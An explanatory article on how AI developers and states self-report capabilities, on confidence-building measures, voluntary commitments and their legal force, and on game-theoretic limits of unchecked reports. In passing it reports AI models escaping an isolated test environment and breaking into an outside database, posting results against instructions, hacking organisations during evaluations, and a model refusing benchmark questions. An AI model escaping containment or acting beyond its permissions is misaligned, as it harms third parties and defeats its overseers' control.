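# Self-reporting of AI and cyber capabilities, and compliance with voluntary commitments

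## What self-reporting is, and why AI and cyber capabilities are hard to see from outside

Self-reporting is the practice of telling others about one's own capabilities, activities or safeguards that they cannot easily observe. Governments have done this for decades in arms control, where they exchange figures on troops, weapons and laboratories. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, now do it too, partly by choice and partly because some laws require it. Both governments and companies know more about what they are reporting than the recipients do, and both have reasons to distort it.

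For example, on 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a curve showing how well its models had predicted text since 2023. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies "rarely share this kind of data". Anthropic had not released the last three models on the curve, which date from August, September and November 2026. According to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, on the company's own overall measure of ability. A rival developer or a foreign government would want to know much more, such as whether the November model can break into a well-defended network. The curve doesn't show this, and someone who has only the curve can't test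 the model to find out.

Regulators had met the same problem earlier in the year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe what they knew. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already run its own trials. The European Union's cybersecurity agency got access in September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it. The agency received Mythos 5, not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). For most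 of that time European authorities relied on the company's word, press coverage and perhaps some conversations with American colleagues, according to heise's *Anthropic*.

### Promises, reports and checks

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, such as an exchange of information, meant to reduce mistrust and misreading between rivals without limiting their forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, lists older examples: direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises, and agreed rules for how hostile navies behave when they meet at sea. States sometimes enter conflicts that neither side wanted because one misjudged what the other could do or meant to do, and CBMs are meant to make such misjudgments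 less likely.

Many CBMs rest on voluntary commitments that no court will enforce. These are public promises that no law requires and that carry no set penalty if broken. In 2023, several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use" (quoted in Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*).

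States can make a firmer kind of promise, which diplomats call politically binding. Each state expects the others to keep it, although it is not a treaty obligation. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention made this kind of promise when they agreed to exchange yearly reports. The term does not fit a company's pledge, because the pledge is not made between states, so people sometimes use another term. When the heads of six technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That phrase has no settled meaning in law or diplomacy. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, so it is a voluntary commitment.

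Verification means checking a report against evidence that its author does not fully control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification as giving one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. If a developer chooses the test, runs it and selects the results to publish, even a careful reader of those results can verify very little. A third-party assessor, an outside body that examines a developer's models or claims, can verify more if it can run a test of its own choosing. Verification is also easier when the report is a declaration, which is a self-report in a set form, because it can be compared with the next report or an inspector's count.

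### Capability, conduct and incidents

A report on capability covers what a model, or a state's cyber force, can do. A report on conduct covers what the party has done about it, such as the tests it ran, the safeguards it installed, or the release it postponed. An incident report covers something that went wrong. People often confuse these, and can then mistake good news about one for good news about another. A model's capabilities can grow, for example, while its safeguards stay the same. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model's ability to supply information about nuclear physics, which is a capability, and its refusal to give a user specific details about building a bomb, which is a safeguard.

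Developers learn what a model can do mainly through tests called capability evaluations. A test of hacking may use a "cyber range", a simulated network full of realistic weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute has one with 32 steps from first entry to final goal. According to pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?*, an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. The result is rather alarming, but it comes from a simulation, and the institute said it could not be certain whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems.

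Evaluations in biology often measure people's performance instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

The results reach the public mostly in two kinds of document. A system card is published with a model and reports the model's tests, abilities and risks. A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the risks of all its models, including those used only inside the company. Because a system card comes with a release, a model that is never released may never get one, and outsiders must wait for the next risk report to learn about it. Both documents usually describe what a model can do and what the developer did to contain it.

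Reports on conduct can be even harder to check than reports on capability, because an outsider can at least ask to try a model but has nothing to try when a company reports a delay. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The post accepts that something moved, because Anthropic's stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, had also reported a delay.

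Incidents are different because they sometimes leave evidence outside the developer's own systems. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes this and a separate episode in which an unreleased model got onto the internet and publicly posted benchmark results against instructions. But only the developer has a record of a near miss, such as a model trying to break out and failing, and Kolt and colleagues note that existing public databases of AI harms do not track near misses.

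### Why inspectors can count missiles but not models

Long-range missiles are large objects, built in factories and deployed in silos, on submarines or on trucks. Satellites can photograph the silos, and where a treaty allows it, inspectors can count what a launcher carries. Flight tests show roughly how far a missile flies, and a count from this month will still be about right next month. Arms control is still difficult, but a false declaration runs a serious risk of discovery. AI and cyber capabilities differ from missiles in almost all of these respects.

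Software leaves little physical trace. A trained model is a very large file of numbers that a person can copy, and a hacking tool may be a few pages of code. Much of the rest of a state's cyber strength lies in skilled people and the access it already has to other people's networks. Hardware is easier to see. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors could visit data centres, count the specialised chips that AI needs and install cameras to check that none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. But even a perfect count would not show what the chips are doing. That is difficult to infer from signs such as power consumption when the owner wants to hide it. A developer can also spread one training run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor groups of only about 5,000 chips.

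The amount of computing used to train a model doesn't track ability very well either, though it is the easiest quantity in AI to count. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, in many cases far less, including models that had advanced the frontier. The order's threshold would therefore have missed some of the strongest models of 2026.

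Civilian and military uses of AI share the same models and chips, so finding them doesn't reveal their purpose the way finding a nuclear warhead does. Shoker and colleagues call AI a general-purpose "enabling technology", and observe that the UN talks on conventional weapons deal with things that the forum has identified as weapons, which leaves out many AI systems that could still affect a conflict. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to twelve large American technology companies and about forty other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software, but an attacker can use the same skill to find flaws and exploit them. Even if a government learned that a rival had such a model and knew what the rival could do with it, the government would still have to guess what the rival planned.

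The strongest models may also stay inside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they sold. Outsiders usually test a model by buying access to it, which they can't do before release. The law may not yet apply to an unreleased model either. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market, as CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* explains. Meanwhile, companies put their internal models to work. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer, so these systems already help to build their successors.

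Even when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, its measured ability depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do. Shoker and colleagues stress that even the people who trained a model often learn what it can do only by probing it. Safeguards can also lower a model's measured ability. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored about 93% and ranked second, but when testers counted refusals as failures, it scored about 56% and ranked 94th. On another test, the safeguards passed some tasks to an older model, so outsiders were partly measuring the older model's ability. Developers can avoid these effects by testing versions without safeguards, which most outsiders never see. Testing errors are more likely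 to understate a model's ability than to overstate it, because a model may fail a test only because it was tested poorly, while passing shows that it has the ability.

The measure in Anthropic's December chart, log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss), has a related weakness. It is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it misses the ability gained in a later stage, in which the model learns from trial and error and can improve a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on this measure and on a general index of ability, where higher is better. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A government that had only the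 loss figures, even if they were reported honestly, would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o1.

Cyber weapons are also hard to report because describing one can make it useless. Many attack tools work through a flaw that the target's owner does not know about. To prove it held such a tool, a state would have to show the flaw, and the owner would then repair it. Missiles do not have this problem, because a rival cannot disable them by learning exactly how many there are. A vague report keeps the tool usable but gives the reader almost nothing to check. The Dutch cybersecurity agency ran into this problem with the flaws found by the Mythos model, saying their impact was "difficult to verify without technical details", according to Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left out of Anthropic's spooky AI party*. Releasing those details before the flaws are repaired would help attackers.

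AI developers face a milder version of this problem, because publishing a test score gives competitors information but leaves the model working. When OpenAI released its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought shared safety measures were worth that disadvantage.

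### The main reporting schemes

Governments have recently tried several ways to find out what developers know. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may submit their most advanced models for government vetting up to 30 days before release. WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* notes that the order describes taking part as voluntary. Later that month, Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the framework for this vetting did not yet exist. In September, Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in the framework.

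Signatories to the accord of September 2026 accept internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump said (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The European Union relies on law instead. From August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises the largest models, could demand access to a model to assess its risks. *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (Report, 2026) described this power in May, when the European Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos.

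| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | On what | Voluntary or legal | Outside check, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | Member states | Other member states | Laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks, past weapons programmes | Politically binding | None |
| Cyber CBMs of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | Participating states | One another | Views of cyber threats, national policies, contact points | Voluntary | None |
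| White House commitments, 2023 | Leading AI developers | US government and the public | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses | Voluntary | Outsiders may look for and report vulnerabilities |
| System cards and risk reports | Frontier developers | The public | Capability and conduct, some incidents | Voluntary in origin; some laws now require parts | Only where the developer or a law brings in an assessor |
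| Log-perplexity curves, late 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The public | Capability, including unreleased models | Voluntary | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Frontier developers | US government | Capability, before release | Voluntary | Government vets the model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six technology companies | A committee of each company's board | Conduct, mainly controls on models | Voluntary | Outside auditor or evaluator |
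| EU AI Act | Developers that place models on the EU market | EU AI Office | Capability, conduct and serious incidents | Legal | AI Office can demand access to models |

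## The case that voluntary reports build confidence

Supporters of voluntary reporting usually begin with what game theorists call the assurance problem. Two rivals would each hold back if they knew the other was doing the same, but neither wants to hold back alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, both may race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Suppose two AI developers must each decide whether to slow down for safety work. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. Let p be the probability one developer assigns to its rival slowing down. Its expected payoff is 4p if it slows down and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it races, so slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to slow down will race. If a believable report raises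 that figure to 75%, the developer will slow down voluntarily.

This depends a lot on the payoffs. If the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no report about the rival would change the decision. That game is the prisoner's dilemma. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes competition between AI companies this way, because a company that ignores safety while others maintain it moves faster, spends less and may take the market. Much of the disagreement about voluntary reports is therefore about which of these games the parties are playing.

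Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre think that rival armed forces are often playing the first one. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for CNAS, a Washington think tank, they describe a military that cuts short its testing of an AI system because it fears that others will deploy theirs first. The others see this and do the same. Horowitz and Scharre call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the fear produces the behaviour that justifies it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the more confident a country is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

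On 30 November 2026, two leading developers said they were in roughly this position. OpenAI wrote that it makes "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It said that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind.

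The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay to the company's next model. He said it would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also moving technical staff to safety work and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

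Both companies held back for some weeks without any assurance about their rivals, so a little restraint evidently doesn't require it, though more restraint might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" whatever its rivals did, but that limits on the speed of progress required coordination across the industry. One would expect a company with an assurance problem to take this position. But any company could comfortably take it, since a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires no action while the others keep going.

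The timing of a report also affects whether other developers can respond. Anthropic announced its delay while it was under way, so another developer could have slowed down too. A developer that learned of OpenAI's September pause only from the November statement would have learned of it too late to do so.

### How a report can change what others do

Most simply, a report can correct an innocent misreading. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could easily have passed for the work of a criminal gang or a hostile state, because it used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. About a week after Hugging Face detected it, in July 2026, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, someone's AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a research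 lab that evaluates AI, saw tactics like those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Unless a developer comes forward, Canadian officials will struggle to know whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

A report also gives readers something to compare a company's later conduct with. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that sorted models into risk levels, and promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the 2023 policy had promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for the next level, and that the current policy did not include them. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. Whether or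 not Anthropic broke its promise, the public could debate the question only because the company had published the promise and kept the old versions of its policy online.

Preparing a report can also lead an organisation to learn things about itself. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Governments have an even greater need to learn about their own capabilities. Shoker and colleagues report from their 2023 workshop that officials can't easily reassure another country about AI capabilities they don't know exist within their own borders.

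The risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain facts that are embarrassing for the company or alarming for everyone else, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. This is decent evidence that the reports are more than advertising. But thezvi doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that an unwilling company would find hard to game. On this view, the reports are useful to the extent that the companies follow the spirit of the exercise.

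Supporters also hope that reporting becomes a habit, so that a party used to answering small questions will answer a large one in a crisis. Anthropic did answer Obsolete, and wrote again after publication to dispute a point. The military record is mixed. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. But in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's armed forces refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues report two explanations from researchers, that the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage and that officers in its system avoid being the one who reports a mistake.

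Amodei adds a mechanism he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but there is at least one public case of a promise spreading. After his September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. According to thezvi, both companies have since let evaluators in but have given them less access than that phrase implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

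### The proposals, and which of them anyone has tried

The 2023 workshop produced the fullest early list of confidence-building measures for AI. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, system cards, labels or hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and the sharing of incident reports, safety tests, and data. They also proposed that rivals test models together or rehearse a crisis in tabletop exercises. A government unwilling to describe its military AI could instead describe its procedures, for example by naming the officials who must approve a worrying capability.

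Shoker and colleagues give several reasons for keeping such measures voluntary. Fewer parties have to agree, and they can change a measure as the technology changes. A state that would not risk its full credibility on a treaty may still try a smaller measure. AI has a further advantage because research on making models safer is partly separate from research on making them more capable. For example, two rivals can share a test for dangerous answers without revealing how to build a better model.

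Voluntary confidence-building measures have developed into verifiable ones before. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the history. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary notice and observation of major military activities. Measures that states could verify followed in 1986, and by 1990 there were on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. But the Cold War was ending by then, and improving relations may have made the inspections possible rather than resulted from them.

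Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for armed forces. It would apply mainly to autonomous systems in the air and at sea, where the forces of rival states regularly meet. If a drone acts aggressively, the other side needs to know whether a person ordered it. Horowitz and Scharre thought an agreement could reduce this ambiguity and the risk of accidental escalation. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

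UNIDIR drew up its own list of possible measures and asked a group of states which they would accept. Puscas stresses that the procedures matter as much as the content, and that the parties must develop them jointly. Agreeing on terminology is a useful early step. In 2013, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a 57-state security body, decided to share lists of their national cyber terms because they saw a risk of misunderstanding one another without agreed terms.

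Companies have tried more of this than governments have. System cards are now routine for major releases. Several developers joined a public test of their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023, and also promised the White House that year that they would work on watermarks. Four of them disclosed hacking by their own models between July and September 2026, though Google did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, four months after the event. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. Among governments' efforts, this comes closest to what the workshop and Horowitz and Scharre had in mind.

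Governments don't agree on what confidence-building measures are for. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have insisted that confidence-building must not replace a binding treaty. Türkiye wants to prioritize it to create better conditions for progress. Britain has argued that states would need it even if they had a treaty. Puscas found that, as of 2024, calls for such measures were growing but states had held no advanced discussions about what the measures would contain. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, presents them as a way forward while talks on military AI are deadlocked.

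### Why a promise nobody can enforce still creates expectations

A public promise changes what other people do. Customers choose suppliers, and recruits choose employers, partly because of such promises. A rival may copy the promise, as OpenAI did, and would then have a grievance if the first company quietly dropped it. People who have relied on a promise feel entitled to an explanation when it changes. They may not get a good one, but a company that refuses to give any does some damage to its reputation.

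Wildeford writes that backsliding can bring public anger and government action, but only if governments and the public are watching. Scheduled events help. Around the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published safety frameworks, Google DeepMind updated its own, and OpenAI reported on its progress. The summit probably influenced the timing. Peer review helps in a similar way, because a missing or evasive report is easier to notice when parties present their reports to one another and take questions.

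Agreed rules also make criticism easier, because a government that objects to a rival's conduct can point to a rule the rival has accepted rather than only express its disapproval. An article in Lawfare makes this point about AI and international security, noting that it is easier to lie when no rules provide the language for "naming and shaming".

The best-known argument for expecting parties to keep their commitments comes from Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join, since they helped write them and could have stayed out. In their view, states that fall short are usually held back by unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change what a country does, and deliberate cheating is less common. If so, clarifying the rule, helping struggling parties, and continuing to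 ask for explanations is often better than punishment. Scholars call this the managerial theory of compliance. Self-reports are central to it because they bring problems to light early enough for someone to deal with them.

AI promises that fit this description are easy to find. Signatories to the White House accord of September 2026 must have "robust" internal controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks which agency or document would decide what counts as robust. A company could honestly believe its controls were robust and still fail to meet the government's reading of the word. Capacity is also a problem. The 2023 workshop noted that small developers may not be able to afford watermarking.

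The theory may not fully apply to AI companies. Chayes and Chayes were writing about treaties between states that must deal with one another indefinitely, whereas a company may believe that a few months' lead will decide who wins the market. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more broadly in 1996 that states often comply because a treaty asks for little that they would not have done anyway. A good record of keeping easy commitments is therefore weak evidence that harder ones will be kept.

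### When a voluntary statement has legal consequences

A company that misrepresents its commitments can get into legal trouble even if they are voluntary. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which may include telling customers that an outside auditor checks the company's safety controls when none does. The Cato Institute sees this power as a way for the government to enforce the White House accord, although it calls the accord a form of self-regulation.

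Privacy is the closest precedent. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking promises to its users about their data, and the settlement imposed an order but no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. FTC enforcement can therefore lead to a serious penalty, but this one took a second offence and eight years, which is a long time in AI. The FTC must also learn of the breach, choose to pursue it, and show that the promise was definite enough to be false. A company can avoid much of this risk by announcing a change of policy before it acts.

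Investors, as well as regulators, can enforce securities law. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for an important false statement in its registration documents even if it did not intend to deceive. Anthropic has been subject to this rule since its stock-market debut on 19 November 2026. Investors can also sue for fraud over other public statements, but they must generally show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Other news may have contributed, but a rise of that size would help an investor argue that the announcement mattered.

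This protection has a gap, because securities law compensates investors for losses and a broken safety promise may not cause any. If a company secretly started training early and gained a lead, its shareholders might profit. Courts also tend to treat general statements, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague to mislead an investor, and the law partly shields listed companies from liability for predictions that come with proper warnings.

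Negligence law offers a third way to hold companies accountable once somebody has suffered harm. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what others in its industry do. Wildeford argues that a voluntary practice can therefore become a legal standard even for companies that never committed to it. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, wants to preserve this liability but doesn't think it is enough on its own to ensure safety. A lawsuit is a poor substitute for preventing a catastrophe whose damages the company could never pay.

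All these rules apply more easily to false statements or careless conduct than to silence, so they may encourage companies to say less. Lawyers will prefer "we aim to test" to "we will test". There is some sign of a related effect in California, where Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the state's AI transparency law that is separate from its own safety policy. In thezvi's view, this shows that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". None of these routes helps much when one government breaks a promise to another.

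If companies don't report voluntarily, a legislature can require them to, and many supporters of voluntary reporting hoped for this from the start. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had first favoured disclosure because nobody yet knew enough to write good detailed rules, and because the evidence it produced could inform later laws. The company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026, Amodei also wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

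## The case that an unchecked report proves little

Sceptics of voluntary reporting base most of their case on the fact that someone who has broken a promise has at least as much reason to report good behaviour as someone who has kept it. Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct downside for the sender and nobody can check it. Such a message should change a reader's mind less the more often a liar would send it too.

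Suppose two governments have agreed to keep some military AI capability below a limit. One of them thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival is complying, and the rival then reports that it is below the limit. A complying rival always reports this. A violator reports it with probability q, and otherwise admits the breach or stays silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

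P(below the limit, given the report) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3q)

If every violator would lie, q is 1 and the probability of compliance is still 70%, so the reader has learned nothing. If half of them would lie, the probability is 82%, and if only one in ten would, it is 96%. A longer or more detailed report helps only if a violator would find it harder to write.

Repeating the report doesn't help much either, because a government that lied last year will probably lie again this year. If the two reports were independent, they would raise the figure to 90% with q at 0.5.

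In the earlier example, each of the two developers will slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If a developer starts with an estimate of 50% and hears its rival promise to slow down, its estimate becomes 1/(1 + q), where q is the probability that a racing developer would make the same promise. This exceeds two thirds only if q is below a half. The "believable report" in that example raised the estimate to 75%, so a racing developer would have sent it at most a third of the time.

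A racing developer has no reason to admit that it is racing. In that example, it gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to slow down whatever it does itself. It would therefore announce a slowdown whether or not it planned one. Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990, and it weakens the hope that talk is enough when both rivals would prefer restraint. People are more trusting than the theory predicts, though. When Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory in 2000, players who could send a message before choosing usually did coordinate on the better outcome, but they had much less to lose than two governments.

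Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much cheap talk can convey when the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose a model's danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants to set controls that match the danger, while the developer wants them 10 points lighter. Exact reports can't work, because the developer would understate the danger and the regulator would learn to adjust upward.

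A coarse report can convey some information. The developer reports "low" for anything under 70 and "high" for anything above, and the regulator responds with controls of 35 or 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like controls of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Every other developer does better by reporting truthfully. If developers wanted controls 25 or more points lighter than the regulator wants, no message would convey anything. The theory therefore predicts that unchecked reports can be worth something but will be vague, and vaguer as interests diverge, even if nobody states a falsehood.

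### When lying pays

To deter a violator from lying, the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure has to exceed the gain from lying. If a successful lie is worth 10 and exposure means a loss of 40, the violator benefits on average from lying until the chance of exposure passes 10/40, or 25%. The loss includes fines, lost customers, staff who leave in disgust and whatever a rival does in return. If the gain is larger than the loss, even certain exposure won't deter the lie. This is a worry with AI companies, which may value a few months' lead above any penalty they can imagine.

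In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, Miles Brundage gives examples of lies that outsiders would struggle to catch. A developer might choose which model to show its auditors, or a military might quietly ignore its own rule about human control of lethal decisions. He thought the White House commitments of 2023 had not made companies' claims credible, and cited continuing public distrust as evidence. His remedies include a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, which would raise the chance of exposure without requiring inspections. He also sees some reason for hope, because rivals have accepted inspections of nuclear weapon sites and chemical factories, where secrecy also mattered greatly.

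A party can also make its message costly. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of doing this. A government can sink costs, by spending now what a bluffer wouldn't, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. The training pauses that OpenAI reported in 2026 look like sunk costs, but outsiders know about them and what they cost mainly from OpenAI. A statement in a stock-market filing comes closer to tying a company's hands, because investors can sue if it is false.

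### What readers can infer from silence

Theory is more hopeful about cases where readers can check whatever a developer publishes but can't force it to publish. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that readers may then be able to infer almost everything the developer withholds from the fact that it stayed silent.

If ten developers have models with risk levels from 1 (safest) to 10 and none of them publishes its level, readers assume each model is average, at 5.5. The developers at levels 1 to 5 would look better by publishing, so they do. The silent ones now average 8, so those at 6 and 7 publish too. The remaining three average 9, so the developer at 8 publishes, and then the one at 9 does. Only the developer at 10 is still silent, and readers can infer that its model is the riskiest. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, governments would hardly need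 to require disclosure.

The argument that silence reveals a bad result fails if readers aren't sure that the developer knows its result, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half the developers at each risk level from 1 to 10 have never run the test. Readers then judge a silent developer less harshly, because it may not have run the test. Tested developers at levels 1 to 6 still publish, but those at levels 7 to 10 stay silent. Readers can't tell them from the untested developers, so they put every silent developer at about 6.4, even one that tested at level 10.

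Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process also stops when publishing itself harms the firm. If publishing hurts a developer as much as one extra point of apparent risk would, the three worst developers stay silent even when everyone has tested.

Both problems are severe for AI and cyber capabilities. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, and a developer that fears a bad result can choose not to run the test. Publishing results also helps competitors. A state that reveals a flaw it can exploit loses the use of it, so states will stay silent about their cyber tools whether they have a large arsenal or nothing to hide. A rival that assumes a silent state is hiding something will often be wrong.

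Readers also tend to be too trusting when information is missing. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no information didn't assume the worst, and senders profited by withholding bad results.

### Promises that are easy to keep

Sceptics also doubt that a good record of compliance proves much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, critics of the managerial theory, argued that researchers should look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. Parties that can't enforce much tend to choose shallow agreements and then keep them. A researcher who sees high compliance and little punishment may wrongly conclude that punishment is unnecessary, when the parties complied because they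 had promised only what was easy to do.

Suppose ten developers each normally test a model for 28 days before release. If all ten promise 30 days and keep the promise, they add 20 days of testing in total. If they instead promise 90 days, and six keep the promise while the other four test for 28 days as usual, compliance falls from 100% to 60%, but the extra testing rises to 372 days.

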